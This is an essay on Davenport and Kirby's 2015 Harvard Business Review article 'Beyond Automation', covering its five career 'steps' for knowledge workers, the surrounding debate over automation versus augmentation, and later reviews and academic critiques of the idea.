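# Davenport and Kirby's "Beyond Automation" (Harvard Business Review, 2015)

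## The automation debate of 2013 to 2015 and the origin of the article

"Beyond Automation", an article about work and artificial intelligence by Thomas H. Davenport and Julia Kirby, was the cover story of *Harvard Business Review* in June 2015. Its subtitle is "Strategies for Remaining Gainfully Employed in an Era of Very Smart Machines". Davenport and Kirby wrote it for knowledge workers, whose work is mainly mental and depends on judgment and decisions, as in law, medicine or accounting. They advised these readers to treat smart machines, their name for software that analyses, learns or decides, as partners, and described five ways to stay employed beside them. People still discuss the article because its question, whether AI will mostly replace office workers or mostly help them, remains open. Davenport later reviewed the forecast in *Decades of Fearing Automation but Hoping for Augmentation*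 and concluded that he and Kirby were correct, "at least for a decade".

In an interview early in 2015, Davenport defined the two terms central to the article's argument. Automation is "the takeover of jobs and tasks by machines", and augmentation is "a situation in which humans and computers combine to create effective and efficient outcomes". *Automation in the Legal Market*, a column in the Canadian legal web magazine Slaw, reported the interview that year.

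Davenport, a sociologist by training, has taught at Babson College in Massachusetts since 1999. His publications before 2015, as listed in his *Curriculum Vitae*, are mainly about knowledge management and analytics. Knowledge management is the study of how organisations store and share what their staff know, and his best-known book on it is *Working Knowledge* (1998, with Laurence Prusak). Analytics is the use of statistics to make business decisions, and his best-known book on it is *Competing on Analytics* (2007, with Jeanne Harris). Software that makes decisions draws on both fields, and Davenport and Harris had already published an article on automated decision-making in 2005. Kirby was frequently Davenport's editor at *Harvard Business Review*, according to a conference biography, Analytics Frontiers' *Tom Davenport*.

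### The fear

Worry about machines in the office was at least sixty years old by then. Davenport often cites a 1954 newspaper story about office work. In it, the US Labor Department counted eight million office employees, 64% more than in 1940, while the International Labor Organization warned that banks and insurers were already cutting staff. *Time* published "The Automation Jobless" in 1961, and in 1964 President Johnson appointed a national commission on automation, which concluded that it did not threaten employment overall.

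By 2015, knowledge workers had come to feel threatened by automation. Davenport spoke of a "third era" in which automation extends to the work of doctors, lawyers and accountants, which had always seemed too unstructured to hand over to machines. In an interview on Interactions' podcast *AI & the Future of Work* some four years after the article, he dryly suggested that the alarm was so loud because knowledge workers write the books and appear on the podcasts.

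Experts disagreed too. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) reported that nearly 1,900 experts surveyed by Pew Research were split about evenly on whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. In a February 2014 poll of leading American academic economists, 88% agreed that automation had not historically reduced US employment. But 43% also agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason median wages had stagnated for a decade, while 28% disagreed.

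### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), of the University of Oxford, produced the most famous number in the debate. They estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", by which they meant automation by computer-controlled equipment.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that scores jobs on standard scales. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each by hand as 1 if current equipment, given enough data, could do all of the job's tasks, and 0 if it could not. They then identified three bottlenecks, the kinds of work engineers still could not get machines to do, and picked nine O\*NET variables to measure them.

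| Bottleneck | Variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, on the 70 labelled jobs to predict the label from the nine scores. For each occupation, the model estimates a hidden "automatability" value *f* and converts it into a probability with the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a value of 0 gives 50% and a value of 2 gives about 88%. They applied the model to all 702 occupations, classed those above 70% as high risk and those below 30% as low risk, and added up the people working in each group in 2010. The high-risk group held 47% of employment, or about 65 million jobs, the medium group 19%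 and the low group 33%.

They also tested the model a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled jobs and checking its predictions against the other half. It scored about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result shows that the hand labels followed the nine scores consistently. But the same group had judged the labels in both halves, so the test would not have detected a shared mistake about what machines can do.

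The 47% is the share of 2010 jobs that were in occupations technology might be able to take over completely, over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, so the figure is not a forecast of unemployment. They left out wages, equipment prices, regulation, public resistance and new jobs. They also left out the case in which a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees time for other tasks, which is the case Davenport and Kirby cared about. Davenport has since remarked, correctly, that the 47% "haven't been automated", but this counts against the popular reading of the study more than against the study itself.

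The number was also an odd one to frighten professionals with, because Frey and Osborne found that the risk fell as pay and education rose. Most management, finance, education and healthcare jobs were in the low-risk group. Paralegals were at high risk and lawyers at low risk, and Frey and Osborne expected automated legal research to complement lawyers' work in the medium term. They were gloomier about knowledge workers elsewhere in the paper, where they described algorithms moving into tasks of "subtle judgement" and cited a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that such software could substitute for about 140 million full-time knowledge workers worldwide. Kate Simpson, who ran knowledge management at a Canadian law firm, wrote in Canadian Lawyer that the nine variables were perhaps not sophisticated enough, or that some of the jobs were in the wrong category.

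### The books

Several books addressed the concern about automation. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued that digital technology would reward people with special skills or the right education, and that there had never been a worse time to have only ordinary skills. Two more pessimistic books followed in 2015. According to Davenport's later summary, Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* predicted that even burger flippers would soon lose their jobs, and Jerry Kaplan's *Humans Need Not Apply* suggested that human jobs were about to become obsolete. Davenport had a competing book, *Only Humans Need Apply* (2016), which he and Kirby developed from their article. Nicholas Carr's *The Glass Cage* warned instead that people who leave a task to software stop learning how to do it, and so cannot step in when the software goes wrong.

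Simpson found all this writing useful but "rather wearying", and was drawn to "Beyond Automation" by its optimism. The economic case for that optimism had already been published.

### Autor's reply

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, presented *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2014. He complained that journalists and expert commentators overstate how far machines substitute for people and ignore how far they complement them. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) developed the point for a wider readership in the summer that "Beyond Automation" came out.

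The mechanism is complementarity. Most work needs several inputs, and improving one does not remove the need for the others. If a machine makes some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the steps that still need a person become worth more.

For example, an accountant might spend ten hours on a client's tax plan, eight gathering and checking figures and two deciding what the client should do. At a fee of $1,000, the accountant earns $100 an hour. If software does the eight hours of figure work for $100 a plan and the fee stays the same, the accountant earns $900 for the remaining two hours, or $450 an hour. Competitors will buy the same software and the fee will drop, but even at $400 a plan the accountant would earn $150 an hour.

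In the same example, each plan now takes a fifth of the human time, so clients must buy five times as many plans to keep every accountant busy. If the lower fee only doubles sales, the profession loses 60% of its hours, though the accountants who remain earn more per hour.

Autor's example was the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Tellers moved from counting cash to selling loans and credit cards. Autor noted that bank deregulation had also encouraged new branches, and that tellers had shrunk as a share of the workforce. He wrote that workers gain if they supply the tasks that the machine complements, so a teller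 who can count money but cannot deal with customers does badly. The gain also shrinks if many other people can easily learn the complementary task, or if customers do not want much more of the product.

How much work is left for people depends on which tasks are codifiable, meaning that someone can write down their steps as rules or a machine can learn them from data. Autor drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell. People recognise a chair or write a persuasive paragraph without being able to state the rules they follow, and a programmer cannot code rules that nobody can state. Machine learning offers a way round this because the software infers the rules from examples. Frey and Osborne thought that, given enough data, almost any task outside their three bottlenecks was already technically automatable. Autor found the same technology "inconsistent",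 sometimes uncannily accurate but typically only so-so. Much of the disagreement was about how fast machine learning would improve.

Both sides knew that past experience could not settle the disagreement. Brynjolfsson and McAfee granted that displaced workers had always found other work. But they argued, according to a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), that the pace and scope of the new technology might leave people with no other work to move into. Autor conceded that no economic law guarantees every adult a living.

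The data of the time were ambiguous about the professions. Growth in highly skilled jobs had slowed markedly after 2000, and one possible explanation was that computers had begun to replace professionals and managers. Autor doubted this because companies replacing expensive staff with software should have been spending heavily on it, but US investment in information-processing equipment and software was 3.5% of GDP in early 2014, a level last seen in 1995. Davenport's third era was therefore more a prediction about where the technology was heading than a measured trend.

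### February 2015

Davenport presented his version of the idea in February 2015, four months before the article appeared. He published a post called "Augmentation or Automation?" on the *Wall Street Journal*'s blog for technology executives and gave an interview to APQC, a non-profit that works on business benchmarking and knowledge management.

The post's main example was a system for medical orders at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group that Davenport had been writing about since at least 2008. When a doctor orders a drug, test or referral, the software checks the order against its rules for best practice. If the order doesn't match, the software asks whether to change it, and the doctor decides. Davenport reported that serious medication errors fell by 55% when two major Partners hospitals adopted the system.

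That figure appears to go back to a much older trial. Bates, Leape and Cullen (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, studied six units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston before and after doctors began entering orders by computer. They wanted to prevent errors that harmed a patient, or could have, and that nobody caught before they reached the patient. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the software's effect from that of other changes on the wards. The software was a rule-checking system from the 1990s, though it was the showpiece in 2015 for partnership with smart machines.

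Davenport concluded from the hospital trial that combining human and computer abilities "leads to a better outcome than either could provide on their own", a line that MIT News highlighted. The trial supports the claim that the combination does better than doctors alone, because it compared doctors who had the software with doctors who did not. It did not test the software writing orders alone, so it cannot show that doctors with the software did better than the software would have by itself.

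The APQC interview was closer to career advice. Davenport said that he and Kirby were working on a book about knowledge workers and smart machines, and he already listed five steps that people could take to augment the machines. He said that knowledge workers are unique in using judgment to make better decisions, and that those who make poor use of the knowledge they have built up stand "a pretty good chance" of losing their jobs.

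Davenport was less optimistic about some kinds of machine. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Era 4.0* (2015), a post from April of that year, he described networks of automated systems, such as those in share trading and power supply, that run too fast for people to keep up with, and called the prospect "a little scary". He also acknowledged that the numbering of such eras is "essentially arbitrary".

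The columnist at Slaw accepted that smart lawyers would pick one of the five steps and find a niche, but argued that each step is a kind of specialisation. A firm whose lawyers specialise in this way, in the columnist's view, will shed many of the people who now do the tasks the machines take over, a difficulty Davenport had not spelled out.

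## What the article argued

Davenport and Kirby began with a history of machines taking over human work in three eras, as they retold it in talks and in their 2016 book and as commentators quoted it at the time. Rick Nelson's column on the article, *Consider robots your team members in a relay race* in Electronic Design, said that machines took dirty and dangerous jobs in the nineteenth century, took dull ones such as routine service and clerical work in the twentieth, and are now taking over decisions. Davenport (2016), in *Only Humans Need Apply*, a lecture in Queensland that shares its title with the book, matched each era to a technology: mechanical systems, then computers that process transactions, then computers that analyse.

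In the first two eras, displaced workers moved from farms to factories, and later from factories to services and offices. Davenport told a meeting of the Massachusetts Technology Leadership Council that "this time, there is no higher ground". The article's wording was more cautious: "it's hard to see the higher ground to which humans might move" (quoted in Aldi, *Automate or Augment?*, 2026).

Davenport and Kirby then asked "what new feats might people achieve" with better thinking machines to help them, rather than the usual question of which human tasks machines will soon do faster and more cheaply. The passage appears in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016). They hoped for work "deepened rather than diminished" by machines, a phrase Simpson quoted in Canadian Lawyer.

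The answers to both questions can be true at once, and neither shows how many people will keep their jobs. Davenport and Kirby relied on Autor's idea of complementarity for the link to employment, and Aldi reports that they quoted Autor's statement of it.

Davenport and Kirby acknowledged that automation would cost jobs. They wrote that every job is a bundle of tasks, which machines take over one at a time. In *Joint Effort*, an extract from the book, they described a job that is 10% automatable. The job survives, but nine people can now do the work of ten. Workers rarely see the computer that replaces them and are instead "nudged, nudged, nudged toward the door". In the Queensland lecture, Davenport gave the example of eight lawyers doing the work of ten, and said he expected the losses to come slowly and "on the margins". But if demand for the work stays the same and each round of software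 removes a tenth of the remaining jobs, 59 of every 100 jobs are left after five rounds.

A few occupations would disappear almost entirely. In *Take This Job and Automate It*, Kirby and Davenport (2016) chose corporate compliance as an example because proving that a company follows regulations relies largely on fixed rules and clean data. They expected layoffs in the field, and noted that only two years earlier the *Wall Street Journal* had called the future "very bright" for people entering it.

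### The five steps

The five steps are the article's advice to everyone else. Davenport said that people can augment machines either by helping a machine that is better than they are at its particular task or by doing the tasks that people still do better. Stepping up, in and forward mostly mean helping the machine. Stepping aside and stepping narrowly mean doing what it does not do, so the word "partnership" fits them less well. In the podcast *Automation, Jobs, & the Future of Work (and Income)*, Davenport, Kirby and Chokshi (2016) rejected the simpler idea that people will do the creative and emotional work while machines do the rest.

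Stepping up means working above automated systems, on questions too broad and unstructured for them. The article recommended an MBA or a PhD as preparation. Davenport and Kirby admitted that this was "the same advice that has always been offered" when automation spreads, and it fits poorly with their remark that higher ground is hard to see. Their book described the job more specifically. In *‘Steps’ to analytics success* (2016), a review of the book for INFORMS, a society of operations researchers, Vijay Mehrotra described people who step up as business leaders who choose which smart systems to buy and manage the upheaval that follows. His example was Craig Brabec, who had just become senior vice president for data and analytics at McKesson after running analytics at Caterpillar. Mehrotra wrote that such jobs are "few in number". Software that could assess a whole business would eliminate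 this option, but the shortage of senior posts rules it out much sooner for most people.

Stepping aside suits people whose strength is taste, tact or craft. The article drew on the psychologist Howard Gardner's idea of "multiple intelligences", abilities that IQ does not measure, and suggested apprenticeship as a way to develop them. Its example was Jonathan Ive, Apple's chief designer, who cannot transfer his taste to a computer. The book added entertainers, artisans, therapists and writers as examples. Davenport also pointed to money managers, who were spending more of their time on clients and less on trading, according to the careers site Vault.

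This step stops being an option if machines acquire the skill, and Davenport defines it as doing what people do better "at least for now". It may also not pay enough to live on. In Experian's *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & The Future of Work w/ Tom Daveport*, an interview given after the book came out, Davenport mentioned writing poetry as one way to avoid computers and conceded that earning a living "can be a problem" in such fields.

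Someone who steps in learns how the software reaches its decisions, watches for bad ones and helps to improve it. In the article's example of a bad decision, a computer rejected Ben Bernanke's application to refinance his mortgage in 2014. It treated his million-dollar book contract and planned lecture career as riskier than his old job, chairing the US Federal Reserve, which he had held for eight years. Anyone who knew lending would have spotted the mistake. Davenport called stepping in the core augmentation role and thought it suited quantitative people. The article advised them to get a strong scientific or technical background and keep their knowledge of the business current. In a 2025 post listed on Thinkers360, Davenport recalled that he and Kirby had expected stepping in to be the most common of the five paths.

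Davenport and Kirby's book describes a lawyer who had missed out on partnership at a firm and was reviewing documents on contract. The lawyer saw that software would soon do this work, went to suppliers' seminars, read a beginner's guide to electronic document review, and ended up with a good job at one of the suppliers. The story is encouraging, but the lawyer already knew the law. Davenport told Experian that automation mostly eliminates entry-level jobs, where people acquire that kind of knowledge. In *AI and the Entry-Level Problem*, he quotes an earlier article in which he and Jeanne Harris wrote that it was "by no means clear where companies will be able to find tomorrow's experts". Stepping in may therefore stop being an option, either because the software makes too few mistakes to be worth checking or because firms run out of people who can recognise them.

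Stepping narrowly means specializing in work that would not be worth the cost of automating. Gary Joyal, the article's example, matches buyers and sellers of Dunkin' Donuts franchises. Davenport and Kirby thought a machine might well be able to do this, but that nobody would earn back the expense of building it. Mehrotra's example was a friend's small Midwestern law firm, a world leader in cases about garage door openers. The step suits people who can stay passionate about one small subject, and online search helps distant clients find them.

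The protection lasts only as long as automation stays expensive. If a system costs $2 million to build and would save $200,000 a year, it takes ten years to pay for itself, and no one will build it. If general-purpose software brings the cost down to $50,000, the system pays for itself in three months, even if it does the task no better than the $2 million version would have.

Stepping forward means building the machines. Davenport and Kirby wrote that "behind every great machine is a person—in fact, many people". The article told readers who chose this path to stay at the leading edge of computer science, AI and analytics, but the book also included product managers, marketers, consultants and entrepreneurs. It profiled Zahir Balaporia, who helped bring smart systems into the trucking company Schneider National. This path is limited because one team can build a system that thousands of offices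 use, so the builders will usually be far fewer than the people whose tasks it takes over. Software that writes software would reduce the number of builders further.

Commentators mostly treated the choice among the steps as a matter of temperament. KMWorld's *Cognitive computing*, a review of the book, told readers to consider how they like to work and whether they enjoy risk. Jarche's *stepping aside* gave each step a leading trait: creativity for stepping up, empathy for stepping aside, deep thinking for stepping in, passion for stepping narrowly and curiosity for stepping forward. This is sensible careers advice, but it doesn't consider whether employers are hiring.

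### The underwriter

Davenport's favourite example was the insurance underwriter, who decides whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. Insurers were among the earliest users of AI, in the form of expert systems that apply written rules. A slide Davenport made in 2015 lists five possible futures for underwriters.

| Step | The underwriter's new work |
|---|---|
| Up | Manages a portfolio of policies, assesses the overall structure of the risk and watches for rules or models that need changing |
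| Aside | Concentrates on communicating with agents and customers |
| In | Becomes expert in the underwriting software and modifies it when necessary |
| Narrowly | Specialises in a line too small to automate, such as business insurance for dry cleaners |
| Forward | Builds automated underwriting systems for insurers or their suppliers |

All five roles use some knowledge of insurance, but they are different jobs. An underwriter who is good with customers may be very bad with rule engines, and very few people in any office will run the portfolio.

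Davenport told Experian that when expert systems arrived, a few underwriters lost their jobs, and most worked alongside them or moved into related work such as talking to customers and agents. He gave no numbers. The history is also a mild test of how workers fare under automation, because a system of written rules can handle only the cases its designers foresaw and leaves the rest to people.

### The case to employers

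Workers can take the five steps only if their employers give them the chance, so Davenport and Kirby also had to persuade managers. They presented augmentation as a rival strategy to automation. An employer who augments uses machines to help the same people take on more work, rather than to manage with fewer people.

Kirby and Davenport made their main argument in August 2015, in a blog post for the Global Peter Drucker Forum, a management conference in Vienna. They were discussing a book by Geoff Colvin of *Fortune*, whose favourite example was Southwest Airlines. Airlines compete on how fully they use their aircraft, and machines make the minute-by-minute decisions involved better than people do. But such systems spread once someone has built one. Software for pricing seats and scheduling crews had become "practically part of the woodwork", and cash machines had likewise given the first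 banks to install them only a brief lead. On this account, Southwest's lasting advantage was its cheerful staff and a culture that let them act as individuals, which rivals cannot easily copy.

Davenport also criticized automation in O'Reilly's *Tom Davenport on mitigating AI’s impact on jobs and business*, calling it "a kind of a downward spiral". He argued that when a whole industry automates, prices and margins fall, and firms find it harder to innovate because they have programmed one way of working into their systems. He told HackerNoon that augmentation was preferable and more likely "in the vast majority of situations".

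The Southwest argument explains lasting advantage well but is weaker on jobs. If handling a claim costs every insurer $100 and automation cuts this to $80, the first insurer to automate gains $20 a claim. When its rivals catch up, competition passes the saving to customers and the gain disappears, as Davenport and Kirby predicted. But an insurer that refuses to automate now spends $20 more per claim than everyone else, so all of them have to automate to keep up. The staff who set Southwest apart are also the ones its passengers meet, so an airline could accept the whole argument, value its cabin crew and still cut its accounts department.

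### Three premises

The article's advice depends on three premises: that a person with a machine does better than either alone, that employers will choose augmentation over the savings from automation, and that the five roles it describes have room for enough people. Davenport and Kirby argued for the first two but said much less about the third.

"Beyond Automation" relies on the premise of human–AI synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Davenport's usual evidence was freestyle chess, in which people play with the help of computers. Stepping in depends most on this premise, because the person and the software work on the same decision.

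Suppose an underwriter misjudges 80 of every 1,000 applications and the software misjudges 50. The underwriter reviews the software's decisions, corrects 80% of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 2% of its sound decisions. This leaves 10 of the old mistakes and adds 19 new ones. The total of 29 is lower than either the underwriter or the software would make alone. Now suppose better software misjudges only 10. The same review leaves 2 mistakes and adds about 20, for a total of about 22, so the insurer would do better to let the software decide alone.

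HackerNoon asked Davenport about the objection that machines may one day be better than people at everything. He replied that it would be foolish to discount the possibility, but it would not happen soon. The underwriter's job is more exposed than that answer suggests, because software can remove the reason for an underwriter to step in on one kind of decision even if it is useless at everything else.

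Davenport and Kirby had some evidence for their view of employers. The summary of their 2016 article for managers, *Just How Smart Are Smart Machines?*, reports that managers expected machines to augment knowledge workers and did not expect to replace them soon. In a later passage quoted in Bob Morris' *Thomas Davenport on the potential impact of augmentation*, Davenport cites surveys in which most managers neither wanted nor expected large-scale automation. He also told Experian about a survey he conducted with Deloitte, in which about 60% of managers who knew of their organisation's work with such technology said it had begun training staff to work with machines. These are reports of intentions and early efforts. But Davenport and Kirby's book also describes an insurance executive who wanted to automate claims processing because lower labour costs would please Wall Street, an attitude Mehrotra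 thought typical.

A firm can also augment its workers and save money at the same time, by giving nine people better tools and laying off the tenth. Davenport and Kirby ran into this difficulty when they wrote that automating compliance could "augment human work on an epic scale" by freeing clever people for more valuable projects. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but it doesn't describe what happens to a compliance officer who loses their job.

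Stepping aside depends most on employers, at least for people who work for someone else. An underwriter who moves to advising customers needs an insurer that will spend some of its savings from automation on better advice. People who step narrowly hardly need employers' goodwill, because they assume firms will automate whenever it is profitable and choose work where it isn't. People who step forward may even benefit if employers choose automation, since someone has to build the systems.

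Stepping narrowly, stepping forward and stepping up depend most on there being enough places. One underwriter who masters insurance for dry cleaners has a secure niche. If fifty do the same, they must share the same dry cleaners, and a market large enough to support all fifty would be worth automating. Not everyone in a profession can become a senior manager, and only so many people are needed to build its software. The columnist at Slaw had already raised part of this difficulty. An individual can succeed by following the advice because most colleagues do not follow it.

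Better machines could open up more jobs if they created enough demand for new kinds of work. "Beyond Automation" held out "growing possibilities for employment" but did not estimate how many jobs. As Mehrotra observed, Davenport and Kirby set aside the dispute over total employment in their book and concentrated on what individuals could do.

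## How management writers used and disputed it, 2015 to 2021

Law firms' knowledge managers took up "Beyond Automation" within months. Kate Simpson, of the firm Bennett Jones, argued in Canadian Lawyer that lawyers who think only about how to codify their present work are in a "race to the bottom". Simpson wanted firms to bring in software when a client's problem calls for it, as a partner brings in a specialist from another department. Davenport and Kirby had advised individuals to "step in", and Simpson extended that advice to whole firms, which would need to know the technology well enough to decide what work to give it.

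To decide when to automate and when to augment, Simpson borrowed a rule from Michael Mills of Neota Logic, a legal software company. Systems automate when the facts and rules are clear, and augment when the context is uncertain and the judgment more subtle. The rule is sensible, but what counts as clear enough to automate changes over time. Simpson's own example, from Carr's book, was driving, which people had thought too instinctive to program until Google showed a working driverless car in December 2014. Mills also had a commercial reason to reassure lawyers, because Neota Logic was selling to the same lawyers whose work its software might take over.

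The columnist at Slaw, who had already objected that each step is a specialisation that leaves many colleagues out, feared that lawyers would fare little better than the 144,000 people Kodak once employed. The columnist had recently seen a disappointing demonstration of ROSS, a legal research tool built on IBM's Watson. Asked whether a former employee may set up a competing company, it found a 1967 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, although there was much newer case law. Knowledge managers who discussed the demonstration afterwards blamed missing material, since legal publishers did not want to give their texts to a competitor. The columnist assumed that ROSS's investors would eventually get the texts. If so, publishers' contracts were part of what protected lawyers in 2015, and lawyers could lose that protection even if the software did not improve.

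It is possible to agree with both writers. Legal work could become more interesting while fewer people do it.

### The book and its reviewers

Davenport and Kirby published *Only Humans Need Apply* in May 2016. Each of the five steps has its own chapter, and these chapters fill about 110 of the book's 250 pages. The last two chapters, on managers and on public policy, go well beyond career advice. The chapter for managers sets out a seven-stage process for planning an augmentation strategy. In it, Davenport and Kirby called augmentation "the only path to sustainable competitive advantage" and predicted that a company that had emphasised it all along "will win big".

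Davenport gave a shorter version of the advice to managers in the Queensland lecture. He said managers should plan for augmentation from the beginning, choose technology that fits the problem, learn to design work for people and machines together, and put someone in charge of this. They should also give their staff "the options and the time" to move into new roles, which matters most to workers but is the easiest item to cut from a budget.

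Davenport and Kirby objected to linking automation with a universal basic income. According to the venture capital firm a16z, which interviewed them on its podcast, they thought the link depressing and even damaging because people need the structure, identity and meaning that work gives them.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. KMWorld's reviewer found the case for augmentation convincing and agreed that complete automation is self-defeating. In March 2017, the reviewer at the blog McGee's Musings praised the case histories, which show task by task how employers divided particular jobs between people and machines, but found the names of the steps "a little cute".

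Two reviewers had doubts about who could follow the advice. Mehrotra, in the INFORMS review, was "more ambivalent" than Davenport and Kirby about how companies would behave, and pointed out that job growth was sluggish, middle-class wages had stagnated and many entry-level jobs had already gone to machines or overseas. Mehrotra was also struck by how much creativity, judgment and entrepreneurial skill people would need, and wondered how to keep students from getting "Stepped On or Stepped Over". In Business Standard's *Human factors in the automation debate*, a reviewer from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, worried about the transition in poor countries such as India. The reviewer also wrote that education policy favours science and technology, which helps people to step in, up or forward, while half of all workers will have to step aside or narrowly. The reviewer gave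 no source for that figure, but the mismatch would be a problem even if the true share were much lower.

None of these reviewers had data on whether the steps work. Simpson, who applied them to law firms, and Davenport, who applied them to insurance underwriters, described what people could do, but neither followed workers to see which steps they took or how they fared.

### The forecasts of 2016

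Davenport's Queensland slides list ten "automatable" knowledge jobs.

| Occupation | Technology that could take over part of the work |
|---|---|
| Teachers and professors | Online content, adaptive learning |
| Lawyers | Software that finds relevant documents |
| Accountants | Automated audits and tax work |
| Radiologists | Automated cancer detection |
| Reporters | Automated story-writing |
| Marketers | Automated ad buying, personalised e-mails |
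| Financial advisers | "Robo-advisors" |
| Architects | Automated drafting and design |
| Asset managers | Index funds, automated trading |
| Pharmaceutical scientists | Software that creates new drugs |

Frey and Osborne had put lawyers and most education jobs in their low-risk group. The two lists are compatible because Frey and Osborne asked whether a machine could do a whole job, while Davenport was looking for jobs where it could do some of the tasks.

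Davenport expected job losses to come slowly, with eight lawyers doing the work of ten, but gave no date, and the effect on a profession depends heavily on the speed. If a profession loses a fifth of its jobs over thirty years, it shrinks by about 0.7% a year, which retirements could easily absorb. If it loses them over five years, it shrinks by more than 4% a year, and new graduates would find very few openings. Davenport also expected productivity gains large enough to pay for retraining and redeploying people "if we want to", but the firm that makes the gains need not spend any of them on the two lawyers who leave.

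In June 2016 Kirby and Davenport were blunter about corporate compliance, where they foresaw layoffs. They wrote that those affected would be "looking for work or lonelier at work, and that stinks". They expected some jobs to survive because software often only flags a likely breach, which a person then has to investigate.

The remaining work could be considerable at first. Suppose a bank's staff used to check 2,000 of its million monthly transactions by hand. If software checks all million and flags 1% of them, the staff have 10,000 cases to investigate. Their findings show which flags were false alarms. If better software flags only 0.1% of transactions, the staff have 1,000 cases to investigate.

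Davenport and Kirby argued that automation would free compliance staff for better projects. They drew on the management writer Peter Drucker, who had complained in the 1980s that regulation wasted educated people on "essentially sterile pursuits".

### *Human + Machine* and the companies

Paul Daugherty and H. James Wilson, executives at the consultancy Accenture, made a similar case in *Human + Machine* (2018), which they wrote mainly for business leaders, according to a 2019 review in UXmatters. Their central idea was the "missing middle", the work between what people do alone and what machines do alone. In this middle, according to their summary for Porchlight Books, people improve AI and smart machines give people "superpowers". They thought a company that merely automated an existing process would achieve only small improvements, and told managers to invent new ways of working.

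Management writers drew their evidence from ordinary business. Cass, reviewing *The Future of Work* and *Human + Machine* for the *Wall Street Journal*, liked the examples from "decidedly unsexy fields" such as equipment maintenance, bank-fraud detection and customer complaints. A reviewer of *Human + Machine* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* put the average AI of the time at the mental level of a toddler.

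Davenport and Kirby started with a worker choosing a career, whereas Daugherty and Wilson started with a company redesigning a process and asked what jobs it would then need to create. The second approach deals more directly with whether employers will provide the roles, but it is less useful to a worker whose employer doesn't want to redesign anything.

The resemblance between the books does not show that Daugherty and Wilson took the idea from Davenport and Kirby. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had urged people to work with machines in 2014, and Davenport and Kirby acknowledged a much earlier source, computing pioneer Doug Engelbart. Davenport and Kirby's influence is easier to document where writers name them. Simpson quoted the article, and so did a writer for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy in 2016. Academic critics cited the book.

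Technology companies also spoke of augmentation, but they did not necessarily take the idea from Davenport and Kirby. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in June 2016 that the company would build intelligence that "augments human abilities and experiences". In January 2017 IBM declared that the purpose of its AI was to "augment human intelligence", and its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, suggested replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "augmented intelligence". Manoj Saxena, a former general manager of IBM Watson, had endorsed Davenport and Kirby's book in its publicity, so at least one person with IBM connections knew it, but that is far from showing that it shaped IBM's policy. Both companies also had a commercial reason to prefer the term, because they sold AI and "augmentation" is easier to market than "automation".

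### Raisch and Krakowski's critique

The most thorough academic criticism came from Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, an essay on three business books: *The Second Machine Age*, *Human + Machine* and Davenport and Kirby's *Only Humans Need Apply*. They cite Davenport and Kirby's book but not the article, and they mainly criticize the advice to employers, which the book summed up as "don't automate, augment". They argue that a company cannot follow this advice for long, because augmentation and automation lead to each other.

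They accept that a manager has to choose between automation and augmentation for a given task at a given time. A company can automate a routine task such as processing expense claims straight away, because someone can write down the rules. Nobody can write down the rules for a complex task, so experts have to work with the software. In one common method, they give it past cases labelled with the right answers, and it infers a model. The experts then look for patterns that reflect chance or bias, remove them and try again. Once the model is reliable enough, the company can let it run without the experts.

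At JP Morgan Chase, experienced human resources managers worked with an AI system for a year to find reliable predictors of how job candidates would perform, and discarded those that were biased. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates. At Symrise, a fragrance company, master perfumers spent two years with software that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between types of customer and combinations of ingredients. The perfumers confirmed, rejected and refined the links, and Symrise then automated the generation of ideas for new fragrances.

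People who step in to correct software can make their own work unnecessary. Each correction an underwriter makes is a labelled example that can help the software improve, until it makes so few mistakes that the underwriter's review no longer helps.

Later evidence suggests that software can absorb expertise in this way. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes a company that trained an assistant on the conversations of its successful support workers and gave it to more than 5,000 staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The company used the expertise to help other workers, so the case supports the claim that machines learn from experts, but not that automation follows. Workers who expect an employer to use their knowledge against them begin to withhold it, which would slow the process.

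Automation may not be permanent. JP Morgan's system learned from the records of existing employees, who had not needed data science. Raisch and Krakowski expect the system to work less well as banking comes to depend on data science, and people will then have to work with the system to rebuild its model. A bank that has let its assessors go may struggle to find anyone who can do this.

Their other argument is that automating one task leads people and software to work together on the tasks around it. At Symrise, perfumers now have to enter the customer's objectives and constraints before the software can propose formulas, and they often adjust those inputs after seeing the results. They then choose a formula and refine it with the software, sometimes changing the doses hundreds of times. Managers at JP Morgan likewise set the system's objectives and make the final choice from the candidates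 it suggests.

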